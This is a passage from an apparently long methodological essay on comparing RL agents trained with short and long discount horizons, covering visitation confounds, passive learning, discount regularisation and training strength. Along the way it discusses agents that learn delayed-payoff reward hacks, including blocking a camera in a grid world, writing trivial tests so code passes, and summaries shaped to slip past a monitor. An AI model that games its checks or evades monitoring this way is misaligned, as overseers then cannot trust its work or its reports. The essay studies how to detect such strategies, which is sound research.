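If the twins also act differently after the set-up, there is no single correct way to calculate how much of the gap comes from their behaviour and how much from the states they visit. For example, if the myopic twin takes the harmful action only 10% of the time after the set-up, its overall rate is 2.1%, which is 11.3 percentage points below the far-sighted twin's. The difference in behaviour accounts for 9.0 of those points when weighted by the far-sighted twin's visits, but only 0.3 when weighted by the myopic twin's. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of state is therefore better than reporting one adjusted total.

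Theoretical work often uses a discounted version of the visitation distribution, in which later steps count for less. Investigators comparing twins should use the undiscounted version, or at least apply the same discount to both twins. If each twin's own discount factor were used, the distribution for a twin trained at γ = 0 would include only the first step of each episode.

### Each twin learns only where it goes

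The states each twin visits also affect what it learns, because each trains on data it generated. If the shares in the example stayed constant over a million training steps, the far-sighted twin would spend 300,000 steps in post-set-up states and the myopic twin 10,000. Suppose the harmful action earns reward immediately in those states. Both twins can then learn it, but the far-sighted twin has 30 times as many steps in which to do so. The twins could therefore act differently after the set-up even though the horizon doesn't change the value of the harmful action.

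In the camera grid world, an agent can push in a second box only if it has blocked the camera. An agent that has done so and is standing beside the box would get a point for pushing it in, whatever its horizon. A myopic agent that never blocks the camera never reaches that state, so its behavior there would depend on its starting weights and on what it learned in other states.

The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes the same limit for language models. Training a model on its own attempts can directly improve its behaviour in the states it visits, while training it on outside examples can expose it to behaviour it does not yet produce reliably.

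It is also harder to compare the twins in the same state when they are language models. Their states depend on the text written so far, so the states differ from the first word the twins choose differently. The investigator has to group states by some shared feature, such as whether the model has already changed a particular file, and states in the same group may still differ in other ways.

### When the visits are the strategy

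Comparing the twins as if they had visited the same states equally often would remove the gap in the example entirely. But if the far-sighted twin takes the set-up action because of the later payoff, its extra visits are a result of the delayed-payoff strategy, and correcting for them would erase the effect that the investigator was looking for.

Whether to correct for the different states the twins visit depends on the question. To find out how much harm the longer horizon causes in total, the investigator should compare the uncorrected figures, 13.4% and 2.4%. Comparing the twins in the same situation instead shows whether the longer horizon changed how the model responds to that situation.

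The best place to detect the strategy itself is usually in the states just before the set-up, which both twins are likely to reach. If the far-sighted twin takes the set-up action at 10% of its opportunities and the myopic twin at 0.2%, that gap explains the difference in later visits. If both take it equally often when they can, the extra visits must have another source. One twin may be better at the task and reach its later stages more often, in which case correcting for the difference in visits makes sense.

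The problem returns in set-ups with several steps. In the version of the grid world where blocking the camera takes three boxes, an agent that rarely places the first box will have few opportunities to place the third, so the comparison should begin with the earliest step at which the twins differ.

### Testing the finished twins in the same states

The easiest remedy is to save a set of states from both twins' episodes and sample several actions from each twin in every state. In the example, both twins would take the harmful action 2% of the time in states before the set-up and 40% of the time in states after it, which would show that they don't differ in how often they take it from the same state. The average over the whole set depends on the mix of states. If half of them came after the set-up, both twins would score 21%, which doesn't describe either twin's ordinary behaviour.

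The myopic twin may have had little or no training in some of these states. Its actions there depend on how the network generalises, which may have little to do with its horizon. With language models, the saved text also contains the other twin's writing. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model trained on a stronger model's text can become unreliable after writing an opening that was rare in its training data.

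The investigator can also have each twin finish episodes from states it reached itself and from states the other twin reached, which gives four combinations to compare. If the harm depends mainly on which twin reached the starting state, the gap between the twins comes from the different states they visit. If it depends mainly on which twin finishes the episode, the twins have learned to act differently from that point on.

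Swapping the twins requires an environment that can resume from a saved state, including any files, websites and conversations. A swapped twin may also be unable to use a set-up it did not create. In the loan task, by the end of training, both twins' summaries lost much of their value when a frozen model made the decision. A low rate of harm after a swap could therefore be due to a lack of coordination.

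*Reweighting* needs only recorded episodes. The investigator weights each of the myopic twin's steps by how often the far-sighted twin visits that kind of state, relative to the myopic twin. In the example, a step after the set-up counts 30 times and an ordinary step about 0.71 times. The myopic twin's weighted rate is 13.4%, so the difference in visits accounts for the whole gap.

However, the weighted rate depends on very few observations. Out of 1,000 recorded steps, only about ten would come after the set-up. Even if those steps were independent, their observed rate of harm could easily range from 10% to 70%, which would put the weighted total between about 4% and 22%. If the myopic twin never visits states after the set-up, reweighting cannot make up for the missing data.

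When states are too varied to group, the investigator can weight whole episodes by how likely each twin was to produce them. These weights quickly become extreme. If each of 64 turns is 10% more likely under one twin, the episode gets a weight of about 450.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that estimating one agent's performance directly from another agent's episodes is severely biased. It avoids the weights by training a model of the environment and simulating the agent being evaluated inside it, so its estimate depends on the simulation's accuracy. An investigator who has both twins can usually run them in the real environment instead.

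### Training both twins on the same data

None of these tests changes what the twins learned. A developer could equalise their experience during training by giving both the same stream of data. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) tested whether an agent can learn from a stream that another agent controls.

The *tandem* setup is based on a 1963 experiment in which Held and Hein linked two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision. In the tandem setup, an active agent plays a video game and learns as usual. A passive agent with the same network design and learning rule trains on the same batches of data in the same order, but its actions never enter the data. Both agents use Double DQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks,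 and start with different random weights.

The passive agent usually failed to learn to play well, both across 57 Atari games and in several smaller environments. After 100 million steps of training on the Atari games, the two agents' *greedy policies*, which always pick the action with the highest estimated value, disagreed on average in more than 75% of the states in their shared training data. Agents that differ only in their random seed can also disagree, so this figure does not measure the effect of passive learning alone.

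The researchers considered three possible causes:

- **Bootstrapping.** Q-learning trains a network partly on its own value estimates, so an early error can grow. When the researchers gave the passive agent the active agent's estimates as training targets, it stopped overrating actions but still played much worse. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the problem without causing it.
- **Gaps in the data.** The active agent rarely takes actions that it rates poorly, so the data contain little about them. If the passive agent overrates one of these actions, it never gets to try the action and find out. Passive agents did relatively better when the active agent acted more randomly, and extra training on the same data made them worse.
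- **Generalisation by the network.** A neural network fills gaps in its data by extrapolating from more common cases, and can do so wrongly. Wider networks had a smaller performance gap. A passive agent that shared every layer but the last with the active agent did about as well as the active agent.

The *forked* version removes the difference in starting weights. The researchers trained one agent normally for a while and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the data from that play. In all but the easiest games, the copy's performance soon collapsed. It also collapsed when it learned by plain regression on observed returns, without bootstrapping.

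A myopic twin trained on a far-sighted twin's data could therefore fail to learn the set-up action because it learned passively, rather than because it was myopic. A fairer comparison would train two passive agents on the same data, one myopic and one far-sighted. Ostrovski and colleagues propose using tandem training in a similar way, to study a change in the learning algorithm while keeping the data the same. When they gave the passive agent a different algorithm, it did much better than with the usual one in some games and worse in others. But if both passive twins play badly, comparing them may reveal little about normally trained models.

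Mixing the data looks more promising. When the passive agent took 10% to 20% of its training data from its own play, the performance gap shrank substantially, and with an even mixture it disappeared. The twins could likewise train on a shared pool, with each contributing half the data. However, the agents in this experiment had the same horizon, so an even mixture might not be enough for twins that behave very differently. The pool would also give the myopic twin far more practice after the set-up than it would normally get.

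### The same problem with yoked animals

Psychologists faced a similar difficulty with *yoked controls*, in which one animal's responses determine when both it and a partner receive something, such as food or a shock. The partner's own responses have no effect on what either animal receives. If the first animal responds more, researchers may attribute the difference to the link between its responses and their consequences.

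In 1964, the psychologist Russell Church argued that the design favours the animal in control even if control itself has no effect. Suppose a rabbit gets a puff of air in the eye after a signal unless it closes its eyelid in time. Each puff helps a rabbit learn to respond to the signal, whether or not it controls the puffs. Suppose also that fast learners need 10 puffs and slow learners need 50.

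A rabbit in control keeps getting puffs until it learns, so it always gets enough. A slow learner yoked to a fast one gets only 10 puffs, which is too few for it to learn. If half the rabbits are slow and the pairing is random, this happens to a quarter of the yoked rabbits. All the rabbits in control then learn and only 75% of their partners do, even though having control did not itself help the rabbits learn.

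Cormier (1974), in *Bias in Avoidance-Yoked Eyelid Conditioning Comparisons*, tested Church's argument in three experiments on 228 rabbits. The methods included matching the pairs before yoking them and yoking animals to themselves. Cormier concluded that the difference between the two groups resulted from bias, and suggested that the same could be true in other studies using the design.

Much like a yoked rabbit, a passive twin learns from data that suit another learner. *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning* describes a way to avoid mismatched pairs by yoking each mouse to itself. Every eighth press of one lever gave the mouse a shock, and the researchers later replayed the shocks at the same times while the mouse had a different lever. The forked tandem experiment is the closest equivalent for neural networks, since both agents start with the same weights. The passive agent's performance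 still collapsed, so matching the twins more closely would not be enough to make passive training safe.

### Shared data for language models

The usual training algorithms make a shared stream even less suitable for language models. GRPO, one of these algorithms, compares how likely an answer is under the updated model with how likely it was under the model that wrote it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that another model's attempts are invalid for GRPO because the calculation assumes that the model being trained wrote the answer.

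PPO and GRPO correct for a small mismatch between the model being trained and the version that wrote the attempts it learns from. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* explains that this mismatch arises because they reuse each batch of attempts for several updates, during which the model changes slightly. The correction is not meant for data from an entirely different policy. Twins start as the same model, so sharing data might cause little trouble at first, but the mismatch would grow as they learned different habits.

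The guide does allow supervised fine-tuning on another model's transcripts, in which a model learns to imitate examples. A developer could fine-tune the twins' common starting model on transcripts that include the set-up action, then train each twin on its own attempts. Both twins would start with some training on the states that follow the set-up action. They would also start with some tendency to take that action, so the investigator would have to look at which twin keeps that tendency.

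### Starting from a model that already uses the strategy

Farquhar and colleagues point out that myopic training with approval could prevent reward hacking either by steering the agent's exploration away from the hack or by failing to reinforce the hack when the agent tries it. Their test with an agent that always blocked the camera at the start, described earlier, separates these two effects.

That agent had plenty of exposure to the hack from the beginning, so lack of exposure could not explain why it stopped blocking the camera. Three runs of the test gave similar results. The change in incentives was therefore enough to remove the strategy in this environment.

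Those incentives included approval that favoured the intended behaviour, so the test does not isolate the effect of the short horizon. To isolate it, an investigator would also need to start a far-sighted agent from the same blocking policy and give it the same approval. If the horizon makes the difference, that agent should keep blocking the camera.

A fuller version would also start both twins from a model that never uses the strategy. If the far-sighted twin learns the set-up action from that start, and the myopic twin abandons it when starting from a model that already uses it, the states they visit at first can't explain the difference. Their experience will still diverge as training continues.

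## Does a lower discount factor also make the learned policy simpler?

Even if the twins visited the same states, they could differ for a reason unrelated to incentives. A lower discount factor also reduces *overfitting*, which is learning chance patterns in the training data that don't hold elsewhere. The myopic twin's behavior may therefore be simpler even if the other twin never learned a delayed-payoff strategy.

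In machine learning, regularisation means anything that reduces overfitting. *Discount regularisation* is the simplifying effect that a lower discount factor has on what a model learns from limited data.

In an invented example, an action reduces the reward by 0.1 now and has no other effect. Three steps later, the agent receives a reward of either 3 or 0 with equal probability, whatever it did. The agent tries the action a number of times, skips it equally often, and then prefers whichever choice had the higher average return. The table gives the chance that it prefers the useless action.

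| Discount factor γ | 20 tries of each choice | 2,000 tries of each choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 44% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 4% | Almost 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

With 20 tries, an investigator would often see the far-sighted twin take an action that accepts a small early loss the myopic twin avoids. The action looks just like a set-up action, but it never raised later reward. The agents' walk to the far corner in Invest was a similar mistake.

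### How many policies can be optimal

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explained the effect by counting policies. They fixed the states, the actions and the reward for each action in each state, but left open where each action leads. If a policy picks one action per state, there are |A|^|S| possible policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. The researchers asked how many of these could be optimal under at least one set of transitions, and proved three things:

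- At γ = 0, only one policy can be optimal, as long as no state has a tie for the highest immediate reward.
- Raising γ never removes a policy from the set.
- For some γ below 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, as long as the highest available reward is not the same in every state.

With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies. Only one can be optimal at γ = 0, and at least 256 can be optimal once γ is high enough.

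The result for γ = 0 follows because a fully myopic agent always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, regardless of which state it leads to.

To show that the set never shrinks, the researchers slow the environment down. Suppose a policy is optimal at γ = 0.5. They build a second environment in which the agent stays in the same state with probability 8/9 at each step and otherwise moves as before. The same policy is optimal in this slower environment at γ = 0.9.

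The third result uses two states that the agent can never leave, one with the highest reward and one with a lower reward. In every other state, the policy's chosen action leads to the better of these two states, and all other actions lead to the worse one. If γ is high enough, the permanent difference in reward outweighs any immediate reward, so the chosen actions are optimal whatever they are. Only the actions in the two permanent states are fixed, so the exponent is |S| − 2.

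A learner with fewer policies to choose from has less opportunity to fit noise. But lowering γ to 0 also excludes every policy that gives up immediate reward for a later payoff. An investigator therefore can't tell from the number of policies whether a particular action disappeared because it was a mistake or because it set up a later payoff.

The theorem also requires fixed rewards. If they could vary along with the transitions, any policy could be optimal at any γ. For unknown rewards, Jiang and colleagues used another measure of complexity, based on how well a set of policies can fit random noise. This measure rose with γ in their simulations, but they did not prove that it always does.

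### What a shorter horizon costs and saves

The researchers also proved a limit on how much return an agent can lose by planning with a lower discount factor γ when a higher one, γe, is used to judge its policy:

loss ≤ R·(γe − γ) / ((1 − γe)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) · √( ln(2·|S|·|A|·N(γ) / δ) / (2n) )

R is the highest possible reward, n is the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state, and N(γ) is the number of policies that can be optimal. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

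The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards. It falls to zero as γ rises to γe and does not depend on the amount of data. The second term is the loss from learning from limited data. It grows with γ but shrinks as data accumulate, and four times as much data halves it. The best γ is therefore often an intermediate value, and it should rise with more data.

The formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. With γe = 0.99 and R = 1, it gives a loss of up to 90 from neglecting later rewards at γ = 0.9, although no policy can earn more than 100 in total.

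Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions. For each problem they created 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 recordings of ten random actions. The agent estimated the rewards and transitions from each data set, then computed the best policy for each of eleven values of γ between 0 and 0.99. They then evaluated every policy in the true problem at γe = 0.99.

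The best γ rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every problem. Even with the largest data sets, the average best γ stayed below about 0.65. An agent that planned with the "correct" value of 0.99 did worse because it relied on its estimates too far into the future.

A hard cut-off on how many steps ahead a planner can look has a similar effect. In the RockSample benchmark, the planner did best with an intermediate cut-off, and the best cut-off grew as the researchers raised the number of simulated runs from 5,000 to 100,000. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem by making the myopic twin with an M-step cut-off instead of a lower γ.

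### The equivalent penalty

*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) showed that lowering the discount factor γ can be exactly equivalent to adding a regularization penalty. The paper studied temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value V(s) of each state s. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the method moves V(s) towards r + γV(s′).

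Suppose one run uses a discount factor γ and another uses a higher one, γe. The two runs produce identical estimates at every step if they start from the same weights, use the same data and the second run has these three changes:

- It adds a penalty of λ·V(s)², with λ = (γe − γ) / (2γ).
- It multiplies all rewards by γe/γ.
- It multiplies the learning rate by γ/γe.

For γe = 0.99, this gives:

| Lower discount factor γ | Penalty λ | Rewards multiplied by | Learning rate multiplied by |
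|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.98 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 4.45 | 9.90 | 0.10 |
| 0 | No finite value | No finite value | 0 |

For example, let r = 1, V(s) = 2 and V(s′) = 3, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a table that stores one value per state. At γ = 0.5, the error is 1 + 0.5 × 3 − 2 = 0.5, so V(s) rises by 0.05. At γe = 0.99, the rescaled reward gives an error of 1.98 + 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 2.95. The penalty subtracts 2 × 0.49 × 2 = 1.96, which leaves 0.99. The reduced learning rate is about 0.0505, so V(s) again rises by 0.05.

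The penalty discourages large value estimates and pulls the estimates for different states closer together, so a few lucky outcomes have less influence. As γ approaches 0, λ grows without limit, so a fully myopic twin has no far-sighted equivalent of this kind.

The matched run with γe = 0.99 is equivalent to the myopic twin, so it is a poor control even though it has the regularisation and keeps the long horizon. Its estimates are identical to those at γ = 0.5, so the set-up action from the worked example also has a negative value in this run. Rescaling the rewards does not change which action is better, so the penalty alone removes the incentive, and a useful control needs a different kind of penalty.

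### When the effect is strong

Amit and colleagues ran tests on small random grids to see when lowering γ helps. It reduced errors most in three conditions:

- The agent had little data.
- The data covered the states evenly. The penalty applies each time a state appears in the data, so it has little effect on rarely visited states.
- The environment mixed slowly, which means that an agent's starting point affects where it is for a long time. A short recording then covers only part of the environment.

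An ordinary penalty on the squared parameters, called an L2 penalty, helped about as much on the grids.

They then trained simulated robots with neural networks, using at most 200,000 steps of experience and 20 seeds per setting. With 200,000 steps, values of γ around 0.99 did best. With fewer steps, lower values generally did better, though the results varied between robots. In separate runs, they kept γ at 0.999 and put an L2 penalty on the network that estimates values. This sometimes helped more than lowering γ and sometimes less, so the two methods are not interchangeable in neural networks.

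### Assuming that actions matter less

Discount regularisation can also be understood as an assumption about where actions lead. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez, 2021) proves that an agent with a lower discount factor chooses the same policy as a far-sighted agent that expects to be moved to a random state occasionally. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) extends the proof to any random move that has the same probabilities after every action.

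The probability of a random move is ε = (γe − γ)/γe. Lowering the discount factor from γe = 0.99 to γ = 0.5 gives ε ≈ 0.49, so the agent plans as if about half of its moves were unrelated to its actions. These random moves add the same amount to the value of every action, so they don't affect which action is best. The agent therefore chooses the same actions as in ordinary planning with a discount factor of (1 − ε)·γe, which equals γ.

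In statistics, an assumption like this is called a *prior*, and it works like a number of imaginary observations added to the real ones. Real data normally outweigh a prior as they accumulate, but here the prior grows with the data. At γ = 0.5, an agent with 20 real observations of an action plans as if it also had about 20 imaginary ones, and an agent with 2,000 real observations plans as if it also had about 1,960 imaginary ones. More data therefore never restore the weight that the myopic twin's lower discount factor takes away from later rewards.

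This also means that a lower discount factor regularises most where the agent has the most data and needs regularisation least. Rathnam and colleagues compared lowering the discount factor with using a prior of fixed size, on 5,000 data sets in each of three small environments. The fixed prior led to clearly better policies in two environments and similar ones in the third.

A fixed prior could serve as a control in a small environment. If the prior is worth 20 imaginary observations and the far-sighted agent has 20 real ones, the agent plans as if its discount factor were about 0.5 and skips the set-up action. With 2,000 real observations, its effective discount factor rises to about 0.98 and the set-up action becomes worth taking, but the myopic twin still skips it.

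At γ = 0, the prior would need infinitely many imaginary observations. Rathnam and colleagues call this case "fundamentally different", because the agent ignores the future completely. A developer who wants to separate the effects of regularisation from those of incentives may therefore learn more by also training twins at several values of γ above 0.

### When the agent cannot see everything

An agent often sees only part of the state. For example, a language model working on a company's servers sees the output of its commands but not everything happening on the machines. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, studied how this affects the best horizon.

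They generated 10,000 random problems with ten states, then merged states so that the agent could tell apart only eight, six, four or two groups, or none at all. For each version, they found the discount factor above which the optimal policy stops changing. This threshold tended to fall as the agent could distinguish fewer groups. When it couldn't tell any states apart, γ = 0 already gave the same optimal policy as higher discount factors.

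They also used PPO to train agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with ten agents for each combination of five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. With no noise, the highest discount factor did best. With mild noise, a lower one could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task.

In a twin comparison, hidden information can therefore change which twin performs better without changing the payoff for the set-up action. Hidden information can also make the twins more alike, because an agent that can't tell when a set-up action would work has less reason to take it.

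### Does this carry over to language models?

Most of this evidence comes from agents that estimate values or build a model of their environment from a fixed dataset. Language models are often trained differently. GRPO doesn't estimate values, so the penalty from Amit and colleagues can't be applied to it. The model also keeps generating new attempts during training, so if a useless action wrongly gets credit, later attempts can correct the mistake.

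Some of the effect could remain. In the coin-toss example, the agent only averages returns, as a simple policy-gradient method does. Far-sighted training of a language model also credits each early action with everything that happens later, including luck. And although the model makes new attempts, it may see the same tasks repeatedly and can then learn their peculiarities. The coding experiment of Farquhar and colleagues used 649 training problems.

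Direct evidence is limited. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, published in June 2026, found that nearly all training frameworks for language models set the discount factor γ to 1, and that developers had not yet systematically used a lower γ as a regulariser.

Discounting shortened answers in the experiments of Ayoub and colleagues, but it rewards short answers directly, so that result says little about overfitting.

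The researchers' tests on new problems are more suggestive. They trained Microsoft's Phi-4 on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on others. With discounting, its accuracy rose from 14% to 19% on the AIME 2025 competition and fell from 37% to 36% on a set of olympiad problems. The paper leaves open whether shorter reasoning generalises better.

A lower γ can also make a model's behaviour less orderly. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that lowering the discount factor on the reward for correct answers made a model switch between approaches more often, quickly abandoning any that did not seem to lead straight to an answer. Performance dropped when γ was too low.

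A low γ does not always help in smaller networks either. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a task in which the same policy is optimal at every γ. An agent that stored a separate value for each state performed well at every γ. When the agent had to share values between neighbouring states, its performance dropped sharply once γ was below a certain threshold, and coarser sharing raised that threshold.

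The paper attributes this mainly to variation between states in the *action gap*, which is how much more the best action is worth than the next best. At γ = 0.5, a reward 20 steps away keeps about a millionth of its weight, so the gap can be vastly larger near a reward than far from it. Twins trained on this task could behave very differently even though both have the same best policy. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) found that high values of γ can make learning less stable.

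Discount regularisation could plausibly explain a difference between twin language models, but the size of its effect is unknown. It is most worth considering when the training set is small or later rewards are noisy. It is a weak explanation for a complicated set-up action that works reliably on new tasks, because a model that was only fitting noise would be unlikely to find one.

### Controls for regularisation

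One control is a *regularised far-sighted twin*, which keeps the long horizon but uses another protection against overfitting, such as an L2 penalty on its weights. Its training could be based on the runs in which Amit and colleagues kept γ at 0.999.

To choose the strength of the penalty, the developer can compare each twin's reward on its training tasks with its reward on new tasks of the same kind. A large drop on the new tasks suggests overfitting. The developer can increase the far-sighted twin's penalty until its drop matches the myopic twin's. A real set-up action should also earn its payoff on the new tasks, so matching the drops does not in itself require the far-sighted twin to give up the strategy.

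A strong penalty may still remove the incentive by accident. When values are stored in a table and the data cover its entries evenly, an L2 penalty is the same as the penalty on squared values, which shortens the horizon. In a language model, a penalty for moving away from the starting model can prevent the model from learning any new behaviour. The developer should therefore add a harmless delayed payoff to the environment, with a similar size, delay and sacrifice of immediate reward, and check that the regularised twin still learns to pursue it.

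Suppose the far-sighted twin takes the suspected set-up action in 60% of episodes and the myopic twin in 2%. The regularised far-sighted twin could then give any of these results:

| Suspected set-up action | Harmless delayed payoff | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | Learned | Overfitting does not explain the difference between the twins |
| 4% | Learned | The far-sighted twin probably learned the action from noise |
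| 4% | Not learned | The penalty was too strong, so the test is uninformative |

The other control is more data. If the far-sighted twin takes an action because of noise, the difference between the twins should shrink as the data grow. In the coin-toss example, more data reduces the far-sighted agent's chance of preferring the useless action from 44% to 1.5%. If the action has a real later payoff, the difference should remain. It may grow, because a far-sighted twin with little data can miss a set-up action.

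This prediction is an inference from the loss formula, in which more data reduce the loss from noisy estimates but not the loss from neglecting later rewards. Jiang and colleagues did not test it on a known delayed-payoff strategy, and their proof does not cover policy-gradient training of neural networks.

The developer should increase the data by adding distinct tasks rather than repeating the same ones, and should keep the number of training updates the same, because longer training could make the set-up action more common for other reasons. For example, one pair of twins could train on 600 tasks ten times each and another pair on 6,000 tasks once each.

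An investigator who already suspects a particular payoff can test that suspicion more directly by giving the payoff whether or not the model takes the set-up action, as described earlier. Both versions of the far-sighted twin then have the same γ, so discount regularisation cannot explain a difference between them.

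## Was one twin trained harder, and when should each stop?

Twins can train with the same settings for the same number of updates and still differ greatly in *optimisation strength*, which is how far training has moved a model towards what its objective rewards. Suppose an unwanted action brings a small immediate reward and a larger later one, and only the far-sighted twin takes it. The later reward might be the reason, but the myopic twin might also have learned too little to find the action. If neither twin takes it, the far-sighted twin may have needed more training.

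### Why the same settings can train one twin harder

The discount factor γ changes the size of the learning signal. *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to propose a complete new solar cell recipe at each step. A fixed model predicts the cell's efficiency, and the reward is the change in predicted efficiency since the previous recipe.

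The researchers trained three algorithms at γ = 0 and γ = 0.99, with otherwise identical settings and 819,200 steps per run. The table gives the average reward per episode at the start and end of training.

| Algorithm | γ = 0 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | −15.7 to −3.9 | −15.2 to −15.4 |
| PPO with memory | −15.6 to −3.1 | −15.5 to −15.4 |
| TRPO, which limits the size of each update | −15.5 to −7.1 | −15.7 to −14.9 |

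All three algorithms improved greatly at γ = 0 and stayed close to random behaviour at γ = 0.99.

The form of the reward may explain much of this. Suppose random recipes have an average efficiency of 20%, and the agent moves from a 20% recipe to a 25% one. It earns a reward of 5. If its next proposal is average, it loses 5, because that proposal is compared with the 25% recipe. The good proposal is therefore worth 5 at γ = 0 but only 5 − 0.99 × 5 = 0.05 at γ = 0.99.

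More generally, for an agent that proposes recipes at random, the signal for a recipe a is about

(1 − γ)·(R(a) − μ)

where R(a) is the recipe's predicted efficiency and μ is the average. Zheng and colleagues offer this as a possible mechanism and not a full explanation, since other parts of the algorithms also affect learning. Many programs rescale advantages to a standard size, for example. That would enlarge the signal of 0.05, but it would enlarge any errors in the value estimates too. Each result also comes from a single run.

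Few rewards cancel out one step later as these do, so most twins should differ less. But if these two models had been twins, the far-sighted one would have learned almost nothing, so its failure to use a delayed-payoff strategy would have been uninformative.

A longer horizon also makes the training signal noisier. In *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train simulated robots on three tasks lasting up to 2,000 steps, with γ set to 0.99, 0.9975 or 1. In one task, the robot has to visit 15 zones, each with its own deadline, and the episode ends if it misses a deadline. Lower discount factors gave better results on all three tasks, even though every robot was scored on its undiscounted return, which only γ = 1 matches.

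To see why, the researchers ran partly trained robots 20 times from the same starting point. At γ = 1, the variance of the return rose steeply with the length of the episode, while at γ = 0.99 it stayed fairly low. Higher variance can greatly increase the number of tries a learner needs. Suppose each reward varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, so the sum of 100 rewards has a standard deviation of 10. A learner that compares average returns would need about 200 tries of each choice before the set-up action's net gain of 2 was twice the standard error. A learner that counts only immediate reward would need about 8 of each to detect the action's immediate loss of 1 equally well.

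Li and colleagues then changed PPO to predict the spread of the return as well as its average, and to learn more cautiously from states where the spread was large. At γ = 1, the new version matched or beat ordinary discounted PPO on every task, and was clearly better on the task with deadlines. It brought no benefit at γ = 0.99. The poor results of ordinary PPO at γ = 1 therefore came at least partly from how it learned rather than from the longer horizon's incentives. This explanation overlaps with discount regularisation, because a noisy return is also easier to overfit.

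A delayed payoff can also take longer to learn because the model may need a second skill to collect it. Suppose the later reward of 3 in the worked example arrives only if the model also acts correctly at the fourth step, which it does with probability q. The set-up action is then worth −1 + 3q, which is positive only when q is above one third. If q is 0.1 early in training, the action is worth −0.7, so even far-sighted training would at first make it rarer.

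The agents in Invest went through a similar phase before they returned to the green banker. An investigator who stopped training then would have found no delayed-payoff strategy.

### The same penalty can hold one twin back more

Developers often add a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from a reference model. For a single choice between two actions, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of taking an action by e^(A/β), where A is how much more the action is worth than the alternative.

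Suppose the reference model takes the set-up action 10% of the time. The action is worth +2 to the far-sighted twin (at γ = 1) and −1 to the myopic twin (at γ = 0). The twins would then settle at these rates:

| Penalty weight β | Far-sighted twin | Myopic twin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.5% | 8.0% | 7.5 points |
| 1 | 45.1% | 3.9% | 41.2 points |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 99.5 points |

The incentives are the same in every row, so an investigator cannot infer the strength of the incentive from the size of the gap alone. Multiplying all rewards by 4 has the same effect as dividing β by 4. So if a lower γ shrinks the differences in return between actions, a fixed penalty will restrain the myopic twin more.

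Tuning can also favour one twin. Ayoub and colleagues chose their penalty weight, and how often to update the reference model, to get the highest accuracy without discounting. They then used the same values with discounting. This suited their purpose because it gave the discounted models no special advantage, but in a twin comparison it could leave the myopic twin less well trained than it could be. In the solar-cell runs, the far-sighted agents could have been at a disadvantage instead, because the agents at γ = 0.99 used the same settings as the main experiments at γ = 0.

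### The weak first-step reward in the coding task

A reward's weight can affect the comparison. In Farquhar and colleagues' coding experiment, only the test score shaped the myopic twin's tests, and it had just a tenth of the weight of the code score.

Suppose a model writes ten tests with valid inputs, but two of them have the wrong expected output. The grader gives 1 point for each correct test and 0.3 for each of the other two, for an average of 0.86. Ten trivial tests with no mistakes would score 1, a gain of 0.14, or 0.014 after weighting.

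Suppose the model then writes correct code. That code fails the two faulty tests but would pass all ten trivial ones, so the trivial tests add 0.2 to the code score. They are therefore worth an extra 0.214 to the far-sighted twin and 0.014 to the myopic one, about a fifteenth as much.

So the myopic twin may have had a small immediate incentive to write simpler tests, because they are easier to get right. Both twins were still making mistakes in their tests after 300 to 400 training steps, and simpler tests could still have reduced them. With equal weights, the incentive would have been ten times stronger, and the myopic twin might have drifted towards simpler tests too. Its varied tests could partly reflect weak training. How much this mattered depends on how the unpublished training code rescaled the two signals.

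A developer could check whether weak training explains the myopic twin's behaviour by training an extra myopic twin with its test score multiplied by ten. At γ = 0, this makes training favour the best-scoring tests more strongly without changing which tests those are. If the extra twin still writes varied tests, weak training is an unlikely explanation. The same change would be less suitable for the far-sighted twin, because it would change how much good tests count relative to passing code.

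A short horizon is meant to remove some training pressure. In the loan task, the monitor's penalty was already close to zero, so the myopic twin had almost no training signal left for its summaries. A developer doesn't need to replace that pressure. Weak training is a problem only if it stops the twin from learning what its own immediate rewards favour.

### Measuring how far each twin has moved

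A common measure is the *KL divergence* from the starting model. In a given state it is

KL = Σ (over all actions a) π(a | s) · ln( π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) )

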